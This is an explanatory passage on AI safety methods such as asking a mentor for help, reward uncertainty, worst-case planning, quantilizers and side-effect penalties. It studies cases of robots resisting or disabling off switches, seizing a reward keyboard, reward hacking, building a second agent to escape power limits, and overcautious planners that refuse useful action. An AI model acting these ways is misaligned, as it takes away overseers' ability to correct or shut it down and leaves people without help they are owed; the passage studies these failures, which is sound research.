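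### Guarantees for agents that ask

Some researchers have tried to prove that an agent can learn safely by asking, without relying on a prior over rewards. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent faces a series of situations and in each either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent should eventually be almost as likely as the mentor to avoid one, while asking in a shrinking share of situations.

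An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 63 per cent chance of causing one within 1,000 steps, so keeping the average risk per step low is not enough. The proof therefore concerns the extra risk over the whole period.

In general, an agent that rarely asks for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. A corridor might be divided into many stretches, where knowing the safe side of one gives no clue to the safe side of any other. An agent that asks a mentor about only a small fraction of them has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess may add only a little danger, but Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case these dangers add up to near-certain catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

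To get a positive result, they assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the mentor would do one thing in situation x, and the agent copies what the mentor did in situation x′, the assumption is

difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. A learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor showed it that action, and asks for help if even that one is too far away. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance limit keeps each one cheap. For example, if L is 0.01 and the limit is 0.1, a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk. Over longer periods the agent uses a stricter limit, and the total extra risk approaches zero.

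The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues say that where nobody is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such a system.

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward. It begins with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell which is which. The agent can't try both, but a mentor can show it the right one. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls towards zero, even when some steps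 are irreversible and no situation repeats exactly.

Progress may be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on both the average shortfall and the rate of asking shrink roughly as

1 / T^(1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. Halving a bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and real problems may be easier.

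These agents would ask about unfamiliar terrain even if a Bayesian robot thought the chance of disaster too small to justify a question. But they still need to know which situations are alike, and that requires an assumption much like a prior. If the robot measures only brightness, lava looks almost the same as dirt, so the robot applies the mentor's advice about dirt to lava. The agent needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which the 2025 paper concedes is "far from trivial", but it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of what makes situations similar.

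### When people don't know the answer

The first calculation assumed that the designer's answer was always right. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the truth, asking at p = 0.03 is still worth about 2.2. If she is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, asking is worth nothing, because even a warning would not raise p above 0.04, so the robot would cross anyway.

The robot can also overestimate how reliable her answers are. Suppose she has never seen this terrain and says it is fine because it looks like sand. If the robot treats her answers as 90 per cent reliable, it will lower its estimate of the chance of disaster from 3 to about 0.3 per cent. That estimate is unjustifiably low, and it gives the robot less reason to ask anyone else.

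Reddy and colleagues similarly worry that people may be unable to judge how a system handles long, complicated tasks, such as running public transport or choosing a sequence of drug treatments, even with a full record of what it would do. They suggest combining their method with techniques that help people evaluate complex behaviour, which could reveal consequences that a person would otherwise miss.

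More explanation may not help a designer who has no settled view. Suppose parents are asked whether a robot should comfort their child at night. They might say yes if the question mentions their lost sleep and no if it mentions the child's attachment to them. They may form a firm opinion only after living with the arrangement for a month. A robot that assumes a fixed true reward will treat their first answer as a noisy report of an opinion they already hold, even though the wording of the question may have produced that answer.

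### When the robot has nothing left to ask

A robot that is unsure of the true reward also has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected reward of 2. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and stops it only when it is bad, letting her decide has an expected reward of 6.

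Now suppose the robot has learned enough to be 99 per cent sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is worth 9.8. Letting the owner decide is worth 9.9 if she never makes a mistake, but only about 9.4 if she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, in which case the robot does better by ignoring her. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot expects to learn nothing more from people, its uncertainty gives it no reason to obey them. A capable robot might disable its off switch while still unsure, if it could learn what it needed in some other way.

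Critics illustrate the problem with a powerful robot that considers three candidate rewards, none of which is the true one. It expects to achieve more under each reward than people would without the robot, so it resists being switched off no matter which one it comes to believe.

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that this example gives the true reward a probability of zero, which they agree would make the approach fail. They also consider a robot that includes the true reward among its candidates but still expects people to be worse off if they switch it off. If the robot is right, resisting shutdown helps people get what they want. If it is wrong, the problem is a mistaken belief, which could undermine almost any approach to safety. They therefore see the objection as being about misspecification, together with the worry that developers will favour systems that act effectively over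 systems with accurate beliefs.

The critics answer that the reply leaves out the case the off switch is for. They want corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, because they expect that the prior will be wrong or that the evidence won't settle what people value. A more intelligent robot wouldn't necessarily correct such an error, because its rule for inferring values partly determines what it counts as a mistake. The robot in Armstrong's heroin example could get better at predicting the person's requests without ever checking that rule.

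The reply is right that full updating adds no new source of error. But including the true reward among the candidates is not enough to answer the critics, because evidence may never single it out. In the shortcut example, training leaves the probability of disaster at 3 per cent. If the designer shouts at the robot to stop and the robot thinks she is 90 per cent reliable, the probability rises to about 22 per cent and the robot takes the detour. If it thinks she is only 55 per cent reliable, the probability rises to about 3.6 per cent and the robot crosses anyway. A robot that considers itself much better informed than its designer might well assume the lower reliability.

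How much this matters in practice depends partly on how soon robots reach that point. While they still have a lot to learn from people, reward uncertainty gives them a reason to ask and to accept correction, and better methods of learning values might arrive before that uncertainty runs out. Developers could also let a system learn as much as possible before giving it any power, then examine its conclusions. Defenders of reward uncertainty accept this advice but would still leave the system some uncertainty, since it is unlikely to have learned everything. However, developers can check its conclusions about lava only if someone thinks to ask about it.

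## What planning for the worst case can fix

When nobody can answer its questions, a robot can still choose actions that would turn out tolerably if the true reward were one of the less favourable candidates. The simplest method, which the IRD robots used, scores each action by its lowest reward among candidates sampled from the posterior. It also needs a reference point on which all the sampled rewards agree, because otherwise arbitrary constants in the rewards could determine which one looks worst. Conditional value at risk is milder. It averages each action's reward over the worst few per cent of cases, so the designer also has to choose a percentage. Another approach uses no posterior and instead limits how far the robot can depart from behaviour that people already trust, so it needs a description of that behaviour.

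### Ten sampled rewards

Suppose the robot in the shortcut example has drawn ten candidate rewards from its posterior. Nine of them give the unfamiliar terrain a small weight (3, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −3), and the tenth gives it a weight of −100. Crossing earns 10 plus the weight, and the detour earns 6 under every candidate. The table also shows the results if the tenth weight is 0 instead.

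| How the robot scores an action | Crossing, if one sample says −100 | Crossing, if none does | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten samples | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Average of the worst two | −41.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Worst sample | −90 | 7 | 6 |

The robot takes the detour under all three rules if the sample includes −100, and crosses under all three if it doesn't, even though the candidates still disagree about the terrain. A cautious rule can respond only to a hazard that at least one candidate includes, and the candidates for unfamiliar terrain come from the prior. A small sample can also miss a hazard that the prior includes. If the probability of a disaster is 3 per cent, ten samples will contain no disaster 74 per cent of the time.

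Even the average planner avoids a one-in-ten chance of disaster, so caution makes a difference only when disasters are rarer. Suppose again that the terrain is worth either −100, with probability p, or nothing. If the robot averages over the worst share f of cases, then

score of crossing = 10 − 100 × p / f, as long as p is no greater than f

With f at 5 per cent, the robot takes the detour whenever p is above 0.2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the average planner. Designers who disagree over whether p is 3 or 5 per cent can now agree on what the robot should do, so their choice is no longer prior-dominated. But the choice is now prior-dominated for designers who disagree over whether p is 0.1 or 0.3 per cent.

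An older measure, value at risk, uses only the outcome at the boundary between the worst 5 per cent of cases and the rest. If p is 3 per cent, that outcome is a gain of 10, so crossing looks safe whether the disaster is worth −100 or −1,000,000. Conditional value at risk is −50 for the smaller disaster and far lower for the larger one.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how much weight the worst cases get:

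score = λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst share f)

At λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the shortcut example, with p at 3 per cent and f at 5 per cent, crossing averages 7 overall and −50 in the worst cases. The robot crosses only if λ is above about 0.98.

They want a compromise because complete caution can be absurd, as with a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also think the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum robot needn't worry as much about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

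The worst 5 per cent of ten samples is half a sample, so the planner needs a definition that doesn't rely on counting whole samples. Brown and colleagues use a standard one:

average of the worst share f = highest value, over all cut-offs c, of c − (average shortfall below c) / f

In the first column of the table, f is 0.2. With a cut-off of 7, only the −90 sample falls short, by 97. The average shortfall over the ten samples is 9.7, which gives 7 − 9.7/0.2 = −41.5. This definition also makes it possible to find the best plan by linear programming, a fast and well-understood method.

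One of their experiments uses a prior and no demonstrations. A factory has to decide whether to replace parts in ageing machines. Under the prior, doing nothing has a low cost on average but a small chance of a very high cost, and that chance grows as a machine gets older. The planner that used the average never replaced anything. The fully cautious one sometimes replaced parts in the middle stages of ageing and always did so in the last. Intermediate settings gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst cases. The cautious planner behaved sensibly because the researchers had put the rare high costs into the prior.

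In the other experiment, the agent saw a single demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator kept to white squares but never visited the top right corner, so the agent couldn't tell whether a shortcut from there through red squares was acceptable. The average planner took the shortcut. Even the fully cautious planner crossed a red square, probably because white squares carried a penalty too and the long way round crossed more of them. When the researchers scored each plan by how much better or worse it did than the demonstrator, the fully cautious planner avoided all red squares. A designer who asks for caution therefore also has to specify what the robot should compare its results with.

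Both versions did better than two earlier methods, but the researchers judged them against the same posterior used for planning. The comparison therefore tests how well the planner handles the uncertainty it is given, but not whether the posterior is right. Brown and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous movements and to environments whose rules the agent doesn't know.

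### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer needs no prior over rewards. It starts from a baseline, a probability distribution over actions that people consider acceptably safe. The agent ranks these actions by proxy reward, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random in proportion to the baseline probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, contrasts this with a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

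Suppose the baseline contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them is a disaster that happens to have the highest proxy reward. An agent that maximises the proxy is certain to choose it. A quantilizer with q at 10 per cent chooses at random among the 100 plans with the highest proxy reward, so its chance of choosing the disaster is 1 in 100. An agent that imitated the baseline would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the baseline, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that no other method earns more proxy reward under the same limit.

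*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap in which only one is rotten. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. People who have never seen lava can't demonstrate how to behave near it. Small risks also add up over repeated choices.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this kind of limit probably isn't worthwhile, because it restricts planning everywhere, not only where it is dangerous. The paper describes short-sighted training as a way to limit planning over long periods without hurting performance over shorter ones. In work it cites, language-model agents trained this way, with feedback on whether a person approved of their actions, avoided multi-step reward hacking.

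The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point has a similar purpose to the quantilizer. In the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. This kind of caution is therefore literally a prior, but over behaviour rather than rewards.

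*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in this approach. The starting model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to allow for many responses, including some the person would never choose, so the penalty restricts the agent least where the predictor has the least evidence. Suppose she would cross lava one time in a million, but the predictor has never seen her near lava and puts the chance at 1 in 100. The penalty for always crossing is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to cross than the predictor expects. That is about 4.6, whereas her true probability would give 13.8.

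Cohen and colleagues prove that such penalties become unreliable for advanced agents. They thought 2024's systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model suggested that the result could matter in practice. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

### An agent that assumes the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that combines worst-case planning with asking for help. The agent considers a set of world-models, each of which predicts its observations and rewards after any series of actions. It selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across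 the selected models.

Suppose the agent has two world-models for the shortcut, one in which the terrain is harmless and one in which it is disastrous. If the agent has to cover 96 per cent of the posterior and the disastrous model has a probability of 3 per cent, the harmless model is enough, so the agent crosses. If the disastrous model has a probability of 5 per cent, the agent has to include it and takes the detour. If the agent has to cover 99 per cent, it takes the detour in both cases. At 96 per cent, it would ignore the 3 per cent chance however terrible the disaster was, whereas a planner that averaged over the models would take the severity into account.

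This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor could expect. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case figure is zero, the lowest possible value.

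Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it handing over to the mentor falls towards zero. Their main safety result is that if the agent covers enough of the posterior, it will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody knows how to describe the event.

The proof relies on a "warning" world-model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Before the event, it makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can make it less probable relative to the true model. As long as the agent considers the warning model, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will prefer any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, it hands control to the mentor. The lack of evidence that left lava's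 weight undetermined also prevents the agent from ruling out the warning model.

The warning model still needs enough probability to be included:

chance that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − share covered) / (prior probability of the warning model)

If that prior probability is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires the agent to cover 99.999999 per cent of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This should make both the true model and the warning model more probable, but the ratio between them comes from the prior and stays fixed. If the true model starts out 1,000 times as probable as the warning model, the agent must still cover about 99.999 per cent.

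The results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. A program must also be able to detect the event within the time and memory limits that define the set of world-models. The safety guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, so the mentor has to avoid the catastrophe too. Calculating the posterior over so many models is impractical.

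In a forum post about the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, michaelcohen (2020) explains informally why much less pessimism might be enough. An agent might have two explanations for its rewards, that they reflect how satisfied its operators are or that they reflect which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard explanation might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considered both explanations would expect little reward from seizing it, because that would dissatisfy the operators, which means low reward under the first explanation. But michaelcohen also warns that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than people at anything. In a comment, Rohin Shah says that it might end up always deferring to the mentor.

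### Is caution only a prior?

Hadfield-Menell defends risk-averse planning as a way to use the vague knowledge that surprises can be catastrophic. He also argued to Filan that planning is one part of an intelligent system and works with a simplified picture of the world. If that picture leaves things out, planning cautiously within it may give better results on average in the real world. He compared caution to the ability to switch a system off, which people can recognise as desirable before they settle on a theory that justifies it.

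The opposing view is that, in principle, caution shouldn't be needed. An agent with a suitable prior would already know that unfamiliar states can be terrible. It would ask before taking a risk if it counted the value of the answer, and it would discount estimates that its own search had probably inflated. People who hold this view may still want some caution as a safety margin.

In the shortcut example, the two views are nearly equivalent. Averaging over only the worst 5 per cent of cases gives crossing the same score as an ordinary average would if the disaster were 20 times as likely. A robot that puts p at 3 per cent therefore decides as if p were 60 per cent.

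But no single prior will match the cautious rule in every decision. Suppose the robot could fence off the terrain, which would gain 20 if crossing it is a disaster and lose 1 if it is harmless. Leaving it alone is worth 0. A robot that put the chance of disaster at 60 per cent would build the fence, for an average gain of 11.6. The cautious robot wouldn't, because in the worst 5 per cent of cases for building, the terrain is harmless and the fence loses 1. The cautious rule treats the same 3 per cent chance of disaster as 60 per cent when disaster would bring a loss, but as zero when it would bring a gain. By the standard of maximizing average value, that is inconsistent.

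### What caution costs

The most obvious drawback of planning for the worst case is lost opportunities. If p is 0.3 per cent, crossing is worth 9.7 on average, so a robot that takes the detour because of the worst 5 per cent of cases gives up an average of 3.7 per trip.

Strict worst-case planning also ignores how probable each candidate is. Suppose the set includes one absurd candidate, with a probability of one in a billion, that gives −1,000,000 for taking the detour. The robot will then cross the terrain to avoid that penalty, even if crossing could give −90. Averaging over the worst 5 per cent of cases is much less sensitive to such a candidate, which would lower the detour's score by only about 0.02.

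Adding candidate rewards can eventually stop a worst-case planner from doing anything useful. If each sampled reward independently has a 1 per cent chance of scoring any given action as a disaster, about 37 per cent of actions avoid that score with 100 samples, but only about 0.004 per cent do with 1,000. Once every available action has the same terrible score, the robot has no basis for choosing between them. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

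In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce excess caution in safe reinforcement learning, where a system earns rewards but must keep a separate cost below a limit. A network called a safety critic predicts the cost of each action. Earlier researchers made the critic conservative by raising its predictions, but this can blur the difference between safe and unsafe actions and leave the system with little guidance. The new method concentrates the extra caution where the critic is uncertain, and doubles it where the predicted cost is above average.

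One test had a simulated car press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Standard critic | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Caution where uncertain | 6.38 | 6.01 |

The new method earned the highest reward and cut the cost by nearly 40 per cent compared with using no critic. But its cost still exceeded the limit, and the conservative critic kept costs lower. In a robot-arm task, the new method did better than the conservative critic on both measures, with a reward of 3.9 compared with −1.5 and a cost of 3.2 compared with 3.9. Results varied a good deal within each method, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

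In all these tests, the environment gave the system a cost signal for each hazard, so the critic had direct evidence about the hazards it encountered. The method of Bethell and colleagues also identifies the actions whose cost estimates are least certain, and estimates those costs from similar actions with more certain estimates. This step made costs lower and more stable in their tests. But if lava's measurements resembled those of dirt, the same step could produce a confident estimate that lava was harmless.

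## When doing nothing is not safe

A cautious robot needs a fallback when it can't tell whether an option is safe. Designers often assume it can do nothing, which works well for a vacuum robot facing an unfamiliar rug but badly for a car on a motorway. The robot can't use worst-case planning to determine whether doing nothing is safe.

### Why caution needs a zero point

As with IRD, adding the same number to every path's reward under one candidate doesn't change how well that candidate fits the evidence. Such numbers don't affect which path a robot chooses if it plans for the average, because they change every path's average equally, but they can if it plans for the worst case.

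Suppose one sampled reward gives −90 for crossing the unfamiliar terrain and 6 for the detour, while another gives 10 for crossing and 6 for the detour. The worst-case planner takes the detour. Adding an arbitrary 500 to both figures under the first reward doesn't change how well it fits the evidence. But the worst result of crossing is now 10 and the worst result of the detour is 6, so the robot crosses, even though the first reward still rates crossing 96 points below the detour.

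Hadfield-Menell told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason, which took him a long time to find. The constants had drifted at random during sampling, so they affected which reward looked worst more than the real differences between paths did. He had to choose a point on which all the sampled rewards would agree.

That choice affects what the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot with two actions. If the designer shifts the measurements so that the second action's features are all zero, that action scores zero under every candidate, and the robot picks it unless the first action is better under all of them.

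For example, suppose one route crosses a square of ice and another a square of sand, both unfamiliar. One sampled reward gives ice 3 and sand −2, and the other gives ice −1 and sand 2.

| Where the designer puts zero | Ice route under the two rewards | Sand route under the two rewards | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 3 and −1 | −2 and 2 | Ice |
| At the sand route | 5 and −3 | 0 and 0 | Sand |
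| At the ice route | 0 and 0 | −5 and 3 | Ice |

On average, the ice route is better by 1 in every row, so a robot that planned for the average would always take it. The worst-case planner switches routes when the zero point moves, although nothing about the routes has changed.

The reference point therefore determines the robot's fallback. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if you want the robot to do something different when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case". The robot can't infer the fallback from its evidence, because it needs one only when that evidence doesn't show what to do.

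### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for Rob. In each case they subtracted the reward of the reference point before looking for the worst case:

score of a path = lowest value, over the sampled rewards, of (reward of the path − reward of the reference point)

The first was Rob's starting state. With this choice, Rob stays there, or tries to, when the sampled rewards disagree strongly about everything else.

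The second was the average set of features Rob would have encountered by following the proxy on the training map. When Rob is unsure, it tries to reproduce those features, for example by covering a similar distance on dirt.

The third was the set of other paths on the new map. For each sampled reward, the researchers subtracted

log of the sum of exp(reward of the path) over every path

The best paths contribute most to this sum, so the score roughly measures how far a path falls short of the best one available. This resembles minimax regret. If every path crosses one square of lava, the lava weight cancels out and Rob chooses by the features it knows about. On the same map, Rob might refuse to move if the starting state were the reference point.

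In a preliminary comparison, the training features worked best. The researchers thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so Rob could usually find a path like those from training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. For instance, a robot in a burning building may have no option that resembles its training.

### A leak and an unfamiliar valve

Suppose a robot is alone in a house when a pipe starts to leak. If the robot waits, there is a 30 per cent chance of damage worth −100, so waiting is worth −30. It could stop the leak by closing a valve of a kind that never appeared in training. With probability p, closing the valve would also cut off something the owner depends on, and that loss would be worth −100. Informed people could put p anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5.

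| Probability p that closing the valve does harm | Closing the valve | Waiting | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | −30 | Close the valve |
| 0.10 | −10 | −30 | Close the valve |
| 0.30 | −30 | −30 | No difference |
| 0.50 | −50 | −30 | Wait |

Closing the valve is better whenever p is below 0.3. Under maximin, the robot compares the lowest expected values, −50 for closing the valve and −30 for waiting, and waits. If p is really 0.01, waiting is worse than closing the valve by 29 on average.

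A designer who thinks waiting is safe might fix its value at zero. Closing the valve would still score −100p, which is negative whenever p is above zero. The robot would then let the house flood even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the valve mattered.

She could have scored waiting at 0 if she had adjusted both options. Closing the valve would then score 30 − 100p, and the comparison would not change. Instead, she dropped the loss from waiting without crediting the valve for preventing it. Hadfield-Menell's team used the starting state as the reference point, which need not lead to this mistake. A flooded house is a different state from a dry one, so the flood still counts if the reward has a feature for it.

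The 30 per cent is also an estimate. If informed people put the chance of flood damage anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent, waiting could be worth as little as −60, and the maximin robot would close the valve. A worst-case planner favours options for which the designer has given a narrow range of outcomes. She may have given a single figure for waiting only because she thought about it less.

### Cases where stopping causes harm

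Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Defining inaction as never having acted doesn't help, because the car may already have been moving when it took over from a human driver. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the point to any task that requires a series of actions and causes harm if interrupted. For example, a surgical robot that has made an incision can't safely stop there.

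When doing nothing isn't safe, the fallback has to be a course of action, such as slowing down and pulling over. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design one, but they say this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider designing safe fallbacks for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

In medicine, an assessment of harm can depend heavily on the choice of default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action, which need not be inaction. They suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice.

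In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. But treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, whereas 10 per cent of all patients die from treatment 2 when they would have recovered without it.

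By this measure, leaving patients untreated causes no harm, because that is the default. If a hospital made treatment 1 the default instead, leaving patients untreated would harm the 30 per cent whom treatment 1 would have saved. The patients and their chances of survival are the same in both calculations.

Language-model agents that use software tools raise the same problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive and a system called POLAR that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Blocking a call is a sensible fallback when the agent is about to delete a file, but it may be a poor one if the agent has already shut down an old database and the blocked call would have started its replacement.

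Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names some things that Claude should never do. A model can obey these prohibitions by refusing. But most of the document describes factors for Claude to weigh, and Anthropic wants it to find the best available action in situations that rules don't anticipate. Refusal is not always the best action. For example, a person who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets no answer may guess wrong. The model's judgement in such a case still depends on what it learned in training, including its implicit prior.

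### Penalties for side effects

Side-effect penalties are another form of caution that requires a fallback. They discourage a robot from changing things that its reward doesn't mention:

reward = written reward − λ × (difference between the world and the baseline)

The baseline represents the world without the robot's interference, and λ sets how much the difference matters.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the robot started. But the world changes even when the robot does nothing, as clock hands move and people rearrange their furniture. The penalty counts these changes too, so the robot gains by preventing them.

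A second baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had never acted. This allows for changes by other people, but it can lead the robot to undo its own good work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot can collect its reward for the rescue, then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

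Stepwise inaction, the third baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the robot drops a vase from a roof, the falling vase will break even if the robot does nothing more, so the robot isn't penalized when it breaks.

Designers can fix this by having the robot predict the later effects of each action and penalizing it for them immediately. But then the robot has no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, when the wind may knock over a vase inside. The robot incurs the full penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it.

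The robot should therefore close the door it opened but not undo the rescue of the vase, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a step towards going shopping. To tell these cases apart, the robot needs to know something about the true reward.

One proposal keeps the second baseline and rewards the robot for as long as the task remains done, so the robot loses reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this might also outweigh the harm from other side effects. Some tasks also have no clear finished state, and a robot that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

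Choosing what to measure is no easier. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Lindner and colleagues add that in some environments almost any action leads to a very different future. A large λ then stops the robot from acting, and a small one may allow serious side effects along with harmless ones. A robot that predicts consequences more accurately will have this problem more often.

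### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring side effects by what the robot could still achieve afterwards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of other goals besides its task. For each one, the robot estimates Q, the total reward it could obtain if it pursued that goal from then on:

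penalty = λ × (sum of the changes in Q compared with doing nothing) / (sum of Q after doing nothing)

Each change in Q counts as positive, whether Q rises or falls. Suppose the robot could obtain 10, 8 and 6 on three other goals if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck, would reduce the 8 to 2. The change is 6 out of a total of 24, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 6/24, or about 0.17.

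The other goals don't need to include the true reward. Turner and colleagues reason that many goals depend on the same things, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue a range of them will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Damaging expensive factory equipment, for instance, interferes with every goal that requires it. Turner and colleagues say λ loosely represents how wrong the designer thinks the written reward might be, so it serves partly as a prior.

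The idea was tested on five small grids. The robot had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
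| Inaction from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stepwise, penalising only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise, penalising gains and losses | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch test shows why the penalty should cover gains as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the robot can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that. The full method also had to predict several steps ahead, and a version without multi-step prediction failed the test.

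Five other goals, generated at random, were enough to prevent side effects. But the grids were so small that the robot could reach almost everything that mattered. A robot's options hardly depend on a vase on the other side of the world, so it would receive almost no penalty if its actions broke one.

The method helps if lava would destroy the robot, because every Q would fall to zero and the penalty would discourage crossing, even if the prior contains no information about lava. It doesn't help in Filan's example, where the robot crosses unharmed but comes out too hot for people to touch. The robot's own options have barely changed, so the penalty is close to zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's options. Naiff and Goel also report an analysis showing that an agent may evade limits on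 its own power by building a second agent, whose abilities don't count towards the penalty.

Researchers still use a modified form of the idea. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that the original method requires the agent to calculate Q for every extra goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version replaces the extra goals with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ as harm occurs. But its guarantee still requires that sufficiently cautious behaviour be safe, and in their method such behaviour means taking a baseline action, such as deferring to a person.

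### Can precaution forbid every option?

Critics of the precautionary principle in law and public policy raise a similar difficulty. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids the robot from closing the valve. Waiting might also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids that too. People who think the principle is a clear guide may be counting only the risks of acting.

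Supporters can restrict the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. If closing the valve might cut off somebody's oxygen and the leak can only ruin a carpet, the robot should wait. But the restricted principle still forbids both options if the leak could also kill someone.

They can also require some minimum of evidence before a risk counts. This keeps far-fetched dangers from paralyzing the robot. But the robot has no direct evidence about a hazard that was missing from its training, so a strict requirement would exclude many of the hazards that were the reason for caution.

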